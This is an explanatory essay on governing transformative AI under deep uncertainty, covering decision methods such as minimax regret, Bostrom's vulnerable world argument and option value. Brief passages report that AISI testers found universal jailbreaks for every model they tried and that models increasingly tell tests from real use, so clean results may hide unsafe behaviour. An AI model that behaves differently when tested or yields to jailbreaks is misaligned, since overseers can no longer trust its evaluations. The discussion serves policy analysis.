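# What a governance regime for transformative AI must do when no measure is known to be enough

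## Why the right measures cannot be named in advance

The governance of transformative AI covers the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules meant to keep very capable AI systems from doing serious harm. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on effects, so it leaves open which abilities would produce the change and whether they would be found in one system or in millions of copies of an ordinary one.

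Nobody can yet show that any particular law, test or technical safeguard would keep transformative AI safe, so nobody knows which measures to enact now. Some policy writers argue that we can still work out what a governance regime must be able to do: see what developers are building, act at points fixed in advance, stop dangerous work, coordinate between countries, cope when safeguards fail and revise its own rules.

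AI could cause several kinds of harm. People can misuse it for fraud, for breaking into computer networks or for help with biological weapons. Developers can lose control of it, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. AI may also disrupt societies, above all through the labour market, where economists disagree about how many jobs will be lost. And it may concentrate power. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that this danger gets less attention than it deserves, referring to companies that entrench monopolies and politicians who use AI against their opponents. Reducing one of these harms can worsen another. For example, a rule that keeps powerful models in a few hands helps prevent misuse but makes concentration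 of power worse.

Three kinds of organisation matter from the start. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Government AI institutes test those models and advise ministers. The best funded is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), with about £66 million a year against $10 million for its American counterpart, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI sees unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers and is not a regulator, so it does not approve or ban models. Outside evaluators are independent groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own.

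### Risk and deep uncertainty

A car insurer does not know which customers will crash this year, but it knows from decades of claims roughly how many will and what a crash costs. It can therefore set a premium that covers the losses and be confident of staying solvent. Economists call this situation risk, meaning that the odds are known even though the outcome is not.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, describes a worse situation, deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. They may also disagree about which outcomes are better. The insurer's method of multiplying probabilities by losses does not work when the parties hold different probabilities and different theories of what causes the loss. Formal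 methods exist for choosing under these conditions, but they do not supply the missing probabilities.

AI policy has both problems, the missing odds and the missing theory of what works.

### How fast, and who expects what

The odds are hard to estimate partly because of how AI models improve. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that a model's average error in training falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and size. It is much harder to predict which practical abilities will come with a given fall in error, and some seem to appear suddenly. Experts misjudge this too. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%.

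The measurements of 2026 have been hard to keep current. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had exceeded that trend as well. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so the set could barely measure further progress.

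This evidence supports only limited conclusions. In the same round of tests, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but AISI cautioned that its results do not show how models would perform against real systems with people defending them. Still, AISI has privileged access, and it nearly halved its own estimate in three months, only for the new estimate to become outdated as well.

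Progress in automating AI research is even faster, if the companies' figures are right. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. Both figures come from a report in the business magazine Inc. Russia on a letter that AISI sent to the British prime minister at the end of November. AISI concedes in the letter that much of its data consists of the developers' own estimates. It adds that scarce computing power, too little new training data, and AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results could slow progress.

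Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will plateau, slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. The OECD prepared four scenarios for the same period, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD assigned no probabilities to these scenarios and judged the evidence too thin to rule any of them out. AISI's directors think AI-assisted research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but say they are highly uncertain.

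The gap is wider on the dangers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Darren Jones, a former British minister, observed in a letter quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks' as Anthropic expert says tech 'could kill all humans'* that others dismiss such warnings as marketing ahead of a stock-market flotation. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and should not be treated as a measurement. The same would be true of a figure of 0.1%, and there is no table of past cases like the insurer's to check either figure against. Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and argue from there, without trying to settle the matter.

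### Nobody knows what works, either

The meaning of caution is much less clear for AI than for floods, because the remedies are uncertain as well as the danger. Uncertainty about the danger alone would be manageable. A water board that cannot predict how high the next flood will be, for example, can add a metre to the dyke because it knows how dykes hold back water.

For technical safeguards, AISI measures how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general trick for getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is real progress, but the testers still got round every system they tried. No one can say how many hours would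 be enough, because that depends on who is attacking and what the model could do for them.

Testing has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves afterwards. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean result may mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. A law requiring every developer to pass such tests would be easy to draft, but it is unclear how much it would improve safety.

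In November, AISI's directors wrote that present safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The techniques may turn out to be adequate, but a government that relied on them today would be doing so without reliable evidence that they will be.

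Legal remedies have also had unexpected results. The United States passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock use the case to argue that rules for a poorly understood technology often miss their target. They also repeat the argument that over-regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. If so, the regulation did more harm than the danger it guarded against. Even someone who disputes the estimate can accept that a safety rule may have effects its drafters would hate.

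Some risks are better understood than others. Fraud and AI-generated abuse are already happening, people have studied them, and governments can borrow from existing law. Bengio and colleagues also report that layered safeguards hold up better than a single one. There is less evidence about more capable systems, and the least where the stakes are highest.

### Too early and too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic reason to doubt that governments can simply wait until they know more. In Collingridge's dilemma, society can easily change a technology's course early on, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so controlling it is difficult and slow.

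Kolt and colleagues find the same problem in AI, where it may be too late to intervene effectively by the time anyone properly understands what the systems do in the world. They compare it to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best in the first days, when officials know least, and achieves little once the virus has spread. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the information improves. The comparison is incomplete because health officials already know in the first days of an outbreak that keeping people apart slows a virus. Nobody knows as surely what reduces the dangers of AI, so acting early offers less of a guarantee.

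Late control is difficult, as Collingridge said, but still possible. Governments removed lead from petrol decades after they had good reason to. AI allows fewer chances to correct mistakes late. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them.

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" when technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt. Winter and Bullock add that much of the delay comes before any rule exists, since a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers. Suppose that a law takes two years from first draft to first enforcement. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months, so under AISI's estimate of an 8-month doubling time, the cyber tasks that models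 can complete will be 8 times as long by then. Under its 4.7-month estimate, they will be about 34 times as long. The drafters would have to know which growth rate to plan for, and the best available estimate changed from the first to the second in the winter of 2025–26.

Bengio and colleagues name a third difficulty, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to those risks.

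The three ideas overlap, and people often treat them as one, but they call for different remedies. Collingridge's dilemma would arise even with a technology that took fifty years to spread, because dependence can build up slowly as well as quickly, so faster lawmaking would not solve it. Faster lawmaking is the right remedy for the pacing problem, which would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the harms were, since parliaments would still need time to act. The evidence dilemma arises when a minister has to decide this month with the evidence available, and better research helps only if it arrives before the decision.

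### Requirements and sufficient measures

A town setting up a fire service cannot know which house will burn, how the fire will start, or whether its engines will be enough on the worst night. It can know that it needs some way to learn of fires, because nobody can fight a fire they haven't heard about. An alarm without engines won't save the town, and even having both may not be enough.

The alarm meets a requirement, which here means something a regime must be able to do to succeed. A regime has to meet every requirement, but meeting them all does not guarantee success. A sufficient measure would by itself keep the risk acceptable, like a sprinkler system that reliably put out every fire in every building. No one knows of such a measure for transformative AI.

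The town can be sure it needs an alarm even if it knows little else about fires. The requirement depends only on the premises that fires may start and that firefighters must find out about them. To show that a given number of engines is enough, the town would have to know how fires spread through its streets, how many could break out at once and how the crews would perform. Forecasters could disagree about all of these points and the town would still need the alarm.

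These premises could be false. Someone who thinks AI will never do serious damage will see no need for any requirements. Someone who believes no institution could ever control transformative AI will also reject the list, because they think meeting every requirement on it would still not prevent disaster.

Another, more practical danger is mistaking a body that can warn of a risk for one that can act on it. AISI could warn the prime minister in November 2026 that AI capabilities might outrun the ability to control them, but it had no power to make any developer stop.

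## Deriving requirements when no remedy is known

The town in the fire-service example could find its first requirement by common sense. A government writing rules for AI has a harder job, because people disagree about which dangers are real and each camp proposes the remedy that fits its own forecast. A four-step procedure gets round some of this disagreement:

1. List the plausible futures, including unlikely ones.
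2. List the candidate policies and estimate how badly each would turn out in each future.
3. Discard every policy that does unacceptably badly in at least one future.
4. Ask what all the remaining policies depend on.

Whatever they all depend on is a requirement, at least for those lists and that standard of what is unacceptable. The people doing the exercise need to agree that each future could happen, but not on how likely it is, so an optimist and a pessimist about AI can do it together.

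### An invented example

Suppose a government considers three futures. In the harmless future, AI never does serious damage, so any restriction is a waste. In the fixable future, AI is dangerous, but developers and governments can correct the problems if they notice them and act. In the unfixable future, AI is dangerous and nobody finds a remedy in time.

The government can choose from four policies. It could do nothing. It could monitor developers and set up standby powers, meaning the legal authority and working capacity to intervene, before anyone needs them. It could license frontier development, requiring prior permission that officials can refuse or withdraw. Or it could prohibit frontier development outright. The table gives invented figures for the loss from each policy, counting both the damage AI does and the benefits society gives up.

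| Policy | Harmless | Fixable | Unfixable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Monitoring plus standby powers | 3 | 15 | 55 |
| Licensing now | 15 | 10 | 35 |
| Prohibition now | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Suppose the government will tolerate a loss of up to 60. Doing nothing fails because it loses 100 in the unfixable future. The other three policies pass. They look very different, but all of them depend on monitoring and a power to intervene. A licensing office has to find any company that trains a model without a licence and make it stop. A prohibition without those abilities would bind only the companies that chose to obey it. Both are therefore requirements for anyone who accepts the table and the tolerance of 60.

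A different tolerance gives different requirements:

| Tolerated loss | Policies that pass | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All four | Nothing |
| 60 | Monitoring plus standby powers, licensing, prohibition | Monitoring and a power to intervene |
| 50 | Licensing, prohibition | The same, plus a rule that nobody may proceed without permission |
| 40 | Licensing | Licensing itself |
| 30 | None | No answer |

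The right tolerance is a judgement about how much harm a society should accept, and it can't be calculated from the losses. People who judge differently will reach different requirements from the same facts. If the tolerance is 30, the government learns from the procedure only that it needs to think of a fifth policy.

### Choosing by regret

At a tolerance of 60 the government still has three policies to choose from. With known odds it could work out the average loss from each. Without them it can use a rule called minimax regret. The regret of a policy is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there. If *L*(*p*, *f*) is the loss from policy *p* in future *f*, then

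regret(*p*, *f*) = *L*(*p*, *f*) − the smallest loss that any policy on the list has in *f*.

The smallest losses here are 0 in the harmless future, 10 in the fixable one and 10 in the unfixable one. Subtracting them gives the regrets:

| Policy | Harmless | Fixable | Unfixable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Monitoring plus standby powers | 3 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
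| Licensing now | 15 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Prohibition now | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is licensing. If a government chose licensing, no other policy on the list would have turned out better by more than 25.

Now suppose the drafters underestimated the loss from licensing in the harmless future, and it is 50 instead of 15. Licensing's largest regret rises to 50, and monitoring plus standby powers becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 45. Changing this one disputed number changes the recommendation but not the requirements, because the same three policies still pass at a tolerance of 60 and still need the same two abilities. This is a practical reason to look for requirements first, since the government can build the monitoring that every remaining policy needs while people are still arguing about licensing.

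One well-known fault of minimax regret is that it ignores the odds even when someone has a fair idea of them. A minister who is 98% sure that AI is harmless, and gives 1% to each of the other futures, expects a loss of 1.6 from doing nothing and about 15 from licensing at its original cost. Under the rule, she should still license. A defender would reasonably ask where she got the 98%, but that doesn't justify treating every listed future as equally worth guarding against.

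Adding a policy that nobody should choose can also change the winner, so a lobbyist could defeat a licensing law by getting a bad option onto the list. Suppose someone proposes subsidising AI development, with a gain of 40 in the harmless future and losses of 90 and 100 in the other two. The subsidy's largest regret is 90, so it cannot win. But it is now the best policy in the harmless future, which gives licensing a regret of 55 there. The largest regret from monitoring plus standby powers stays at 45, so that policy wins.

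### Testing policies against many futures

Robust decision-making is a more elaborate version of this procedure. It does not require minimax regret, although some analysts use regret as a measure. A robust policy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today fit our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

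Robust decision-making starts with a policy and looks for the futures in which it fails, whereas conventional analysis looks for the best policy under a forecast. The analyst runs a computer model many times under different assumptions and marks the runs in which loss or regret is too high, then uses statistical software to find a simple description of those runs. For a reservoir, the description might be that demand grows quickly and the rains fail several years in a row. The analyst changes the policy to deal with that combination and runs the model again.

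The improved policy often includes a way of changing course. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too far. People who disagree about the cost of cutting emissions can all accept such a policy, because it adjusts to whatever the cost turns out to be.

Water planners have used these methods repeatedly. The methods suit AI less well, because no accepted model connects a licensing law to the number of accidents it prevents. The loss estimates have to come from the judgement of whoever fills in the table, and running the calculation ten thousand times would not improve them. People can still use the exercise to find which assumption they are arguing about.

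A more basic objection is that whoever chooses the list of futures determines the answer. For example, removing the unfixable future from the invented table lowers the worst loss from doing nothing to 60. All four policies then pass, and because they have nothing in common, both requirements disappear. Adding a future can change the answer just as much. If a later government turned its AI powers against its opponents, at a loss of 70 under every policy except doing nothing, the other three policies would fail. Doing nothing already fails in the unfixable future, so no policy would pass.

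People can also leave out a future by honest mistake. In 1954 American scientists calculated that Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they were about to test, would yield 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) explains that the scientists had assumed only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. A list of possible futures based on their range would have left out the one that happened.

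Nothing fully solves this problem, but it helps to let people who disagree add their own futures, and to publish which requirements depend on which futures. In the invented example, both requirements depend entirely on the unfixable future. Anyone who rejects them therefore has to claim either that this future cannot happen or that a loss of 100 is acceptable if it does.

### Ruling out the alternatives

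Bostrom's argument is the best-known attempt to derive requirements for a whole civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. We cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it, because we cannot un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

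Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even very unpopular crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems where national security is at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

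Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would be able to try. Other technologies could cause a disaster even without such people, by rewarding whichever great power attacks first or by giving millions of people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up. He suggests that a race to superintelligent AI could resemble the first-strike case, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful.

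Bostrom derives the requirements by elimination, starting with four possible ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police individuals extremely effectively, or govern globally. Stopping technological development altogether would require almost everyone in the world to stop inventing, which he considers unrealistic and, if it were possible, a catastrophe in itself. Changing motives would achieve little against bombs that anyone can make. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut that kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because very few people are needed to cause destruction with a powerful enough technology. He concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world requires both policing and global governance.

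He also argues that these capacities must exist before the danger is plain. The warning might come only hours or days ahead, while building a system of surveillance and response takes years. The world also can't count on reaching agreement in an emergency. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. As one answer, he considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. This part of the argument applies to AI even if the rest does not, because it requires only that the warning may be shorter than the time needed to prepare.

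The larger conclusion is weaker than it looks, mainly because it covers every possible black ball. Dealing with all of them may require policing every individual, but a regime for AI has to deal with only one technology. Bostrom himself recommends narrower measures for biotechnology, such as tracking equipment and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff. He considers them partial and perhaps temporary, but they might still be enough in a field where the dangerous work needs rare skills or expensive machinery.

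He also weighs downsides unevenly. He rules out stopping technology partly because of its downsides, but he openly leaves those of mass surveillance and world government almost entirely aside. He claims only that the hypothesis provides a reason for both capacities, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he treats its truth as an open question. He therefore does not conclude that the world needs a surveillance state.

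Bostrom describes a kind of black ball that well-meaning and well-coordinated people release by accident because they wrongly judged it safe. Stronger policing and a world government would not prevent this, since the authorities would have approved the technology themselves. Such a mistake is a serious possibility with AI because tests do not reliably predict a system's later behaviour. A regime therefore also needs some way to discover its own errors, which neither of Bostrom's two capacities provides.

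### Reasoning from what is unusual about AI

Another way to derive requirements is to ask how AI differs from what governments already regulate. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, do this for machines that greatly exceed human intelligence. They assume, without trying to prove it, that such machines may arrive this century.

They want conclusions that people with different politics can accept, so they avoid recommending a particular amount of equality, speed or central control. Instead, they ask which way the special circumstances of superintelligent AI should shift a person's current position. If *X* is the weight a person gives a goal today, and *Y* is the new circumstances, they look for a simple function *f* that turns *X* into the weight the person should give that goal under *Y*. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the diagrams in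 which an arrow at every point shows a direction of movement.

Creating superintelligence would expose everyone alive to some risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Someone who cares at all about fairness should therefore want her to receive some of the benefits if things go well. The more they care about fairness, the more strongly they should want this.

Bostrom and colleagues list twelve such aims. Three directly concern what a regime must be able to do. "Conditional stabilization" means that someone takes drastic measures in time if countries' failure to coordinate would otherwise bring catastrophe. "Speed and decisiveness" means that the regime can make decisions rapidly and implement them globally. "Adaptability" means that governments can change rules and norms to fit new circumstances.

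Kolt and colleagues reach a similar list by a different argument. They compare AI to power grids and financial markets, where small faults can spread through connected systems and cause enormous damage. They say policymakers need to be able to act early and on a large scale, to keep adjusting the rules as conditions change, and to set risk thresholds that suit such systems. Large-scale action matters because one faulty model may run in thousands of places at once. Human inspectors could not check them all, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks.

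Their argument about thresholds is that the harm from delay often grows exponentially, while the burden of acting early often grows only linearly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage from a fault starts at 1 and doubles every month, while precautions add a burden of 5 a month. After three months, the damage is 8 and the burden is 15, so waiting looks sensible. After five months, the damage is 32 and the burden is 25. After eight months, the damage is 256 and the burden is 40. Kolt and colleagues would therefore have regulators act on interim test results when these point to dangerous capabilities.

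The calculation depends on the doubling. If the fault stays in one closed system, or engineers repair it in the second month, the precautions are wasted. Kolt and colleagues accept that systems with few connections probably pose less severe risks, and they leave the thresholds to later work. Their case for early action is strong where a regulator has reason to expect that harm will spread, but much weaker as a general rule for AI.

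Everything on both lists would be good to have, but an item is a requirement only if a regime could not succeed without it. Sharing the benefits is a requirement if success includes justice, but not if success only means preventing disaster, because a regime could be safe and grossly unfair. Designers therefore have to say what they mean by success. Conditional stabilisation easily qualifies as a requirement, but mostly because its definition includes success. It doesn't specify who should act or with what powers.

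Bostrom and colleagues' entry on speed requires that governments be able to keep up with AI, either by deciding faster or by slowing its development so that ordinary decision-making has time to work. Quoted without the second option, the entry would sound like an argument for emergency powers.

The twelve items are also in tension with each other. One is fast AI progress, so that people now alive can enjoy the benefits, and another is caution while superintelligence emerges. The method gives a direction for each aim but doesn't determine how much of one to give up for another. Bostrom and colleagues also don't claim that their list is complete. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's commentary, objects that one cannot tell what portion of the key desiderata they think they have found. This is a problem for anyone using the list as a checklist, since a regime could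 meet all twelve desiderata and still fail because it missed one that isn't listed.

### Working back from a safe outcome

An argument that has circulated among AI safety researchers works backward from a future in which the dangerous period that begins with transformative AI is over for good. For that to be the case, five conditions must hold. The people, institutions or machines that control the technology must keep out anyone who would use it to cause havoc (exclusivity) and aim at a good future rather than narrow or short-term goals (benevolence). They must not be overthrown or decay into something worse (stability), and their AI systems must work as intended (alignment). Society must also be able to survive and recover from disasters that happen anyway (resilience).

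Comparing the conditions shows that alignment achieves little alone. An AI system that faithfully carries out its user's wishes is aligned, but it endangers everyone else if that user is a terrorist. Someone also has to keep such systems out of terrorists' hands.

One reply is that most of this has little to do with AI, because any technology that makes destruction easier raises the same political problem. On this view, solving alignment would at least leave some time before the next danger, during which politics might change a good deal. A counterargument is that many of the tools, such as auditing models and controlling the supply of chips, are specific to AI. Both points can be true, and they affect how long a regime for AI must last. A few decades of safety would be a success if better institutions followed, but not if the regime were supposed to end the danger permanently.

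The five conditions are also not equally necessary. Exclusivity matters if one bad actor could do irreparable harm, but much less if defenders with similar systems could contain that actor. It also makes benevolence and stability harder to secure, because the fewer people control the technology, the more depends on their character and on who replaces them. Benevolence is hard to use as a design requirement, since every government and company will claim to have it. An observable requirement is more useful to a designer, such as whether anyone outside the controlling group can see what the group does and remove it from control.

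These derivations all support acting in time, and most also support some form of wider coordination or control. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but it would count for more if they were independent. Bostrom wrote one of the arguments and co-wrote another, and the five-condition argument builds on his earlier work on superintelligence. Kolt and colleagues come from law, computer science and mathematics, so their support for early and adaptable action is more independent evidence.

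### From a requirement to a particular law

The most common mistake in deriving requirements is to treat one way of meeting a requirement as if it were itself required. Suppose a legislator shows that a regime must be able to stop dangerous development, and then that a licensing law would make this possible. It does not follow that the country needs a licensing law, because courts with the power to halt a project, or an emergency order prepared in advance, might work as well.

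When the list of candidates is short, it is easy to mistake the only policy that passes for a requirement. In the invented table, licensing was the only policy to pass at a tolerance of 40, so it counted as a requirement. If we add compulsory insurance, backed by a court that can stop uninsured work, with losses of 10, 20 and 38, it passes too, and licensing is no longer required. Anyone who says that only one law will work is claiming that every alternative fails, including those nobody has thought of yet.

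A real need to act does not settle what to do. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger of nuclear weapons. Once the letter and further pressure had convinced the American government that it had to act, it set out to build the bomb as quickly as possible. Many of the scientists accepted this because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Bostrom notes that they carried on after Germany's defeat.

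A supposed requirement may also be false. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an online reference entry, quotes Bertrand Russell telling the House of Lords in 1945 that making war rare was not enough, and that unless the world abolished great wars, cities would become heaps of rubble with corpses around them. The world did not abolish war, and no country has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki. Perhaps deterrence and treaties were enough and Russell had overlooked them, or perhaps the world was lucky. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. We cannot tell which view is right from one run of history. Russell's example should make anyone hesitate before saying that civilisation will end unless a particular condition is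 met.

Even a true requirement may be impossible to meet, or meeting it may do more harm than good. A measure can be necessary for success and still not be worth attempting, because the attempt may fail or success may be unlikely even with the measure in place. Roughly, a measure is worth having if the chance of success it adds, multiplied by the value of success, outweighs its downsides, and that added chance depends on whether the other requirements are met.

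Suppose success needs all six of the abilities listed at the start, from seeing what developers build to revising the rules, and a government has an independent 80% chance of achieving each. The chance of having all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Making one of them certain raises it to 33%, which might justify a large expense. Now suppose the chance of coordinating with other countries is only 10%. The chance of having all six falls to about 3%, and making any one of the other five certain adds less than a percentage point. The same spending on domestic monitoring would then raise the chance of success by about an eighth as much as before.

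The sum is an exaggeration, because real abilities come in degrees and good monitoring catches some dangers without any treaty. A government that cannot coordinate abroad may still be right to build a monitoring system. But it should justify the cost by the harms that monitoring can reduce on its own, not by the value of a complete regime it is unlikely to achieve.

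## Deciding how much to restrain before the evidence is in

Building monitoring and standby powers takes years, and a government has to decide what developers may do in the meantime. That decision depends partly on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The classic account, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considers whether to develop a natural area. A government that waits a year can still flood a valley for a reservoir, but it cannot undo the flooding. Arrow and Fisher showed that comparing average benefits makes building now look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the value of what the government could learn by waiting.

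### What a delay is worth

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer wants to scale up a new kind of AI system. If the system is safe, society gains 10. If it is harmful, society loses 40 and nobody can undo the damage. The chance of harm is 15%, so scaling up now is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 on average, and a government that had to approve or refuse today should approve.

It could instead wait one period and run tests, at a cost of 10% of the value. Let *q* be the chance that the tests reveal the harm if the system is harmful, and suppose they never raise a false alarm. The tests then avert a loss of 40 with probability 0.15*q*, which is worth 6*q*. Waiting is therefore worth

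0.9 × (2.5 + 6*q*).

If the government learns nothing while it waits, waiting is worth 2.25, which is less than going ahead. Waiting becomes the better choice once *q*, the share of harmful systems that tests catch, exceeds about 5%. If tests catch half of all harmful systems, waiting is worth 4.95, almost twice as much as going ahead.

The government needs to wait only as long as further testing is worthwhile. If each new round of tests independently catches half of all harmful systems, the chance of harm falls from 15% to about 8% after one clean round and about 4% after two. A third round would not quite be worthwhile, so the developer should go ahead after two clean rounds.

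The answer depends on the chance of harm. At 5%, the tests have to catch about 42% of harmful systems to justify the delay, and if the chance is below about 2.4%, even perfect tests do not justify it. The answer depends just as much on whether scaling up can be reversed. If the developer could withdraw a harmful system at a loss of 2 instead of 40, scaling up now would be worth 8.2 and waiting would be worth at most 7.65.

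Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of harm from transformative AI, so a minister cannot use this calculation to decide what to do. People can still use it to find out what they disagree about. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 5% and someone who puts it at 15% should both accept a delay for tests they think would catch half of harmful systems, and both should oppose a pause without tests.

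### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the example, the tests work equally well whether or not anyone is using the system. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) makes the same assumption in a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If there is, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage in each of these grows with the technology's capabilities.

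Society learns from the passage of time. If the disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ*, so every year without one is mildly good news. With an invented starting belief of 15% and *λ* of 0.2 a year, five quiet years reduce the chance that a disaster will ever come to about 6%. A sector should switch when

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is what the sector gains now from switching. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck. It multiplies the current belief in a disaster, *μ*, by the rate of arrival and by the chance *η* that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds the old technology's lost output to the lasting damage. In it, *δ* measures the damage, *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future,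 and the two *g*s are growth rates.

As *μ* falls, more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest. The best path therefore starts slowly and usually speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because the last term in the formula becomes very large as *g*ₙ approaches *ρ*. Faster improvement makes future damage worse, and it also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefits lie far ahead. Early on, faster improvement can instead make the technology spread faster, because it also makes switching more attractive.

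Firms would adopt the technology too fast if they bore only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this. If a government cannot set them, it can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

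All of this assumes that, over time, society learns as much about an unused technology as about a widely used one. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead models people as discovering harm only by using AI, with wider use making them more likely to notice it.

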